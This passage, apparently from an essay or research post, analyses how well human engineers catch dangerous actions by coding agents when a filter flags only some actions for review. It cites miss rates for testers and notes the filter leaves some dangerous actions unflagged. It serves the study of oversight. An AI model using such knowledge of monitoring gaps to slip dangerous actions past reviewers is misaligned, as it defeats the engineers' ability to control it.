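People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as in laboratory searches for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, for example. If filtering makes an agent's requests to an engineer rare, the engineer might be less prepared for a dangerous one.

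However, only the target is rare in those searches, and an inspector may look at hundreds of bags without finding one. The closest match is an engineer without a filter, who sees hundreds of harmless prompts for every dangerous one. Rarity may partly explain why Anthropic's testers caught a much smaller share of bad requests than Yan's participants, who saw such requests often.

Good filtering makes requests both rarer and more precise. In the earlier calculation for auto mode, about one flagged action in six was dangerous, but the engineer never saw 17% of the dangerous actions because the filter didn't flag them. To make up for that, someone who stops 13.6% of dangerous actions without a filter, as Anthropic's testers did, would need to stop only 16.4% of those that remain.

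Whether people do improve is less certain. Filtering didn't help Yan's participants refuse more of the unrequested actions. But even without the filter, about four in ten of their prompts deserved a refusal, so they had little reason to stop reading and probably hadn't lost any attention for the filter to restore. The case that matters most for coding agents, where precision starts near zero and a filter raises it to one in six, is untested.
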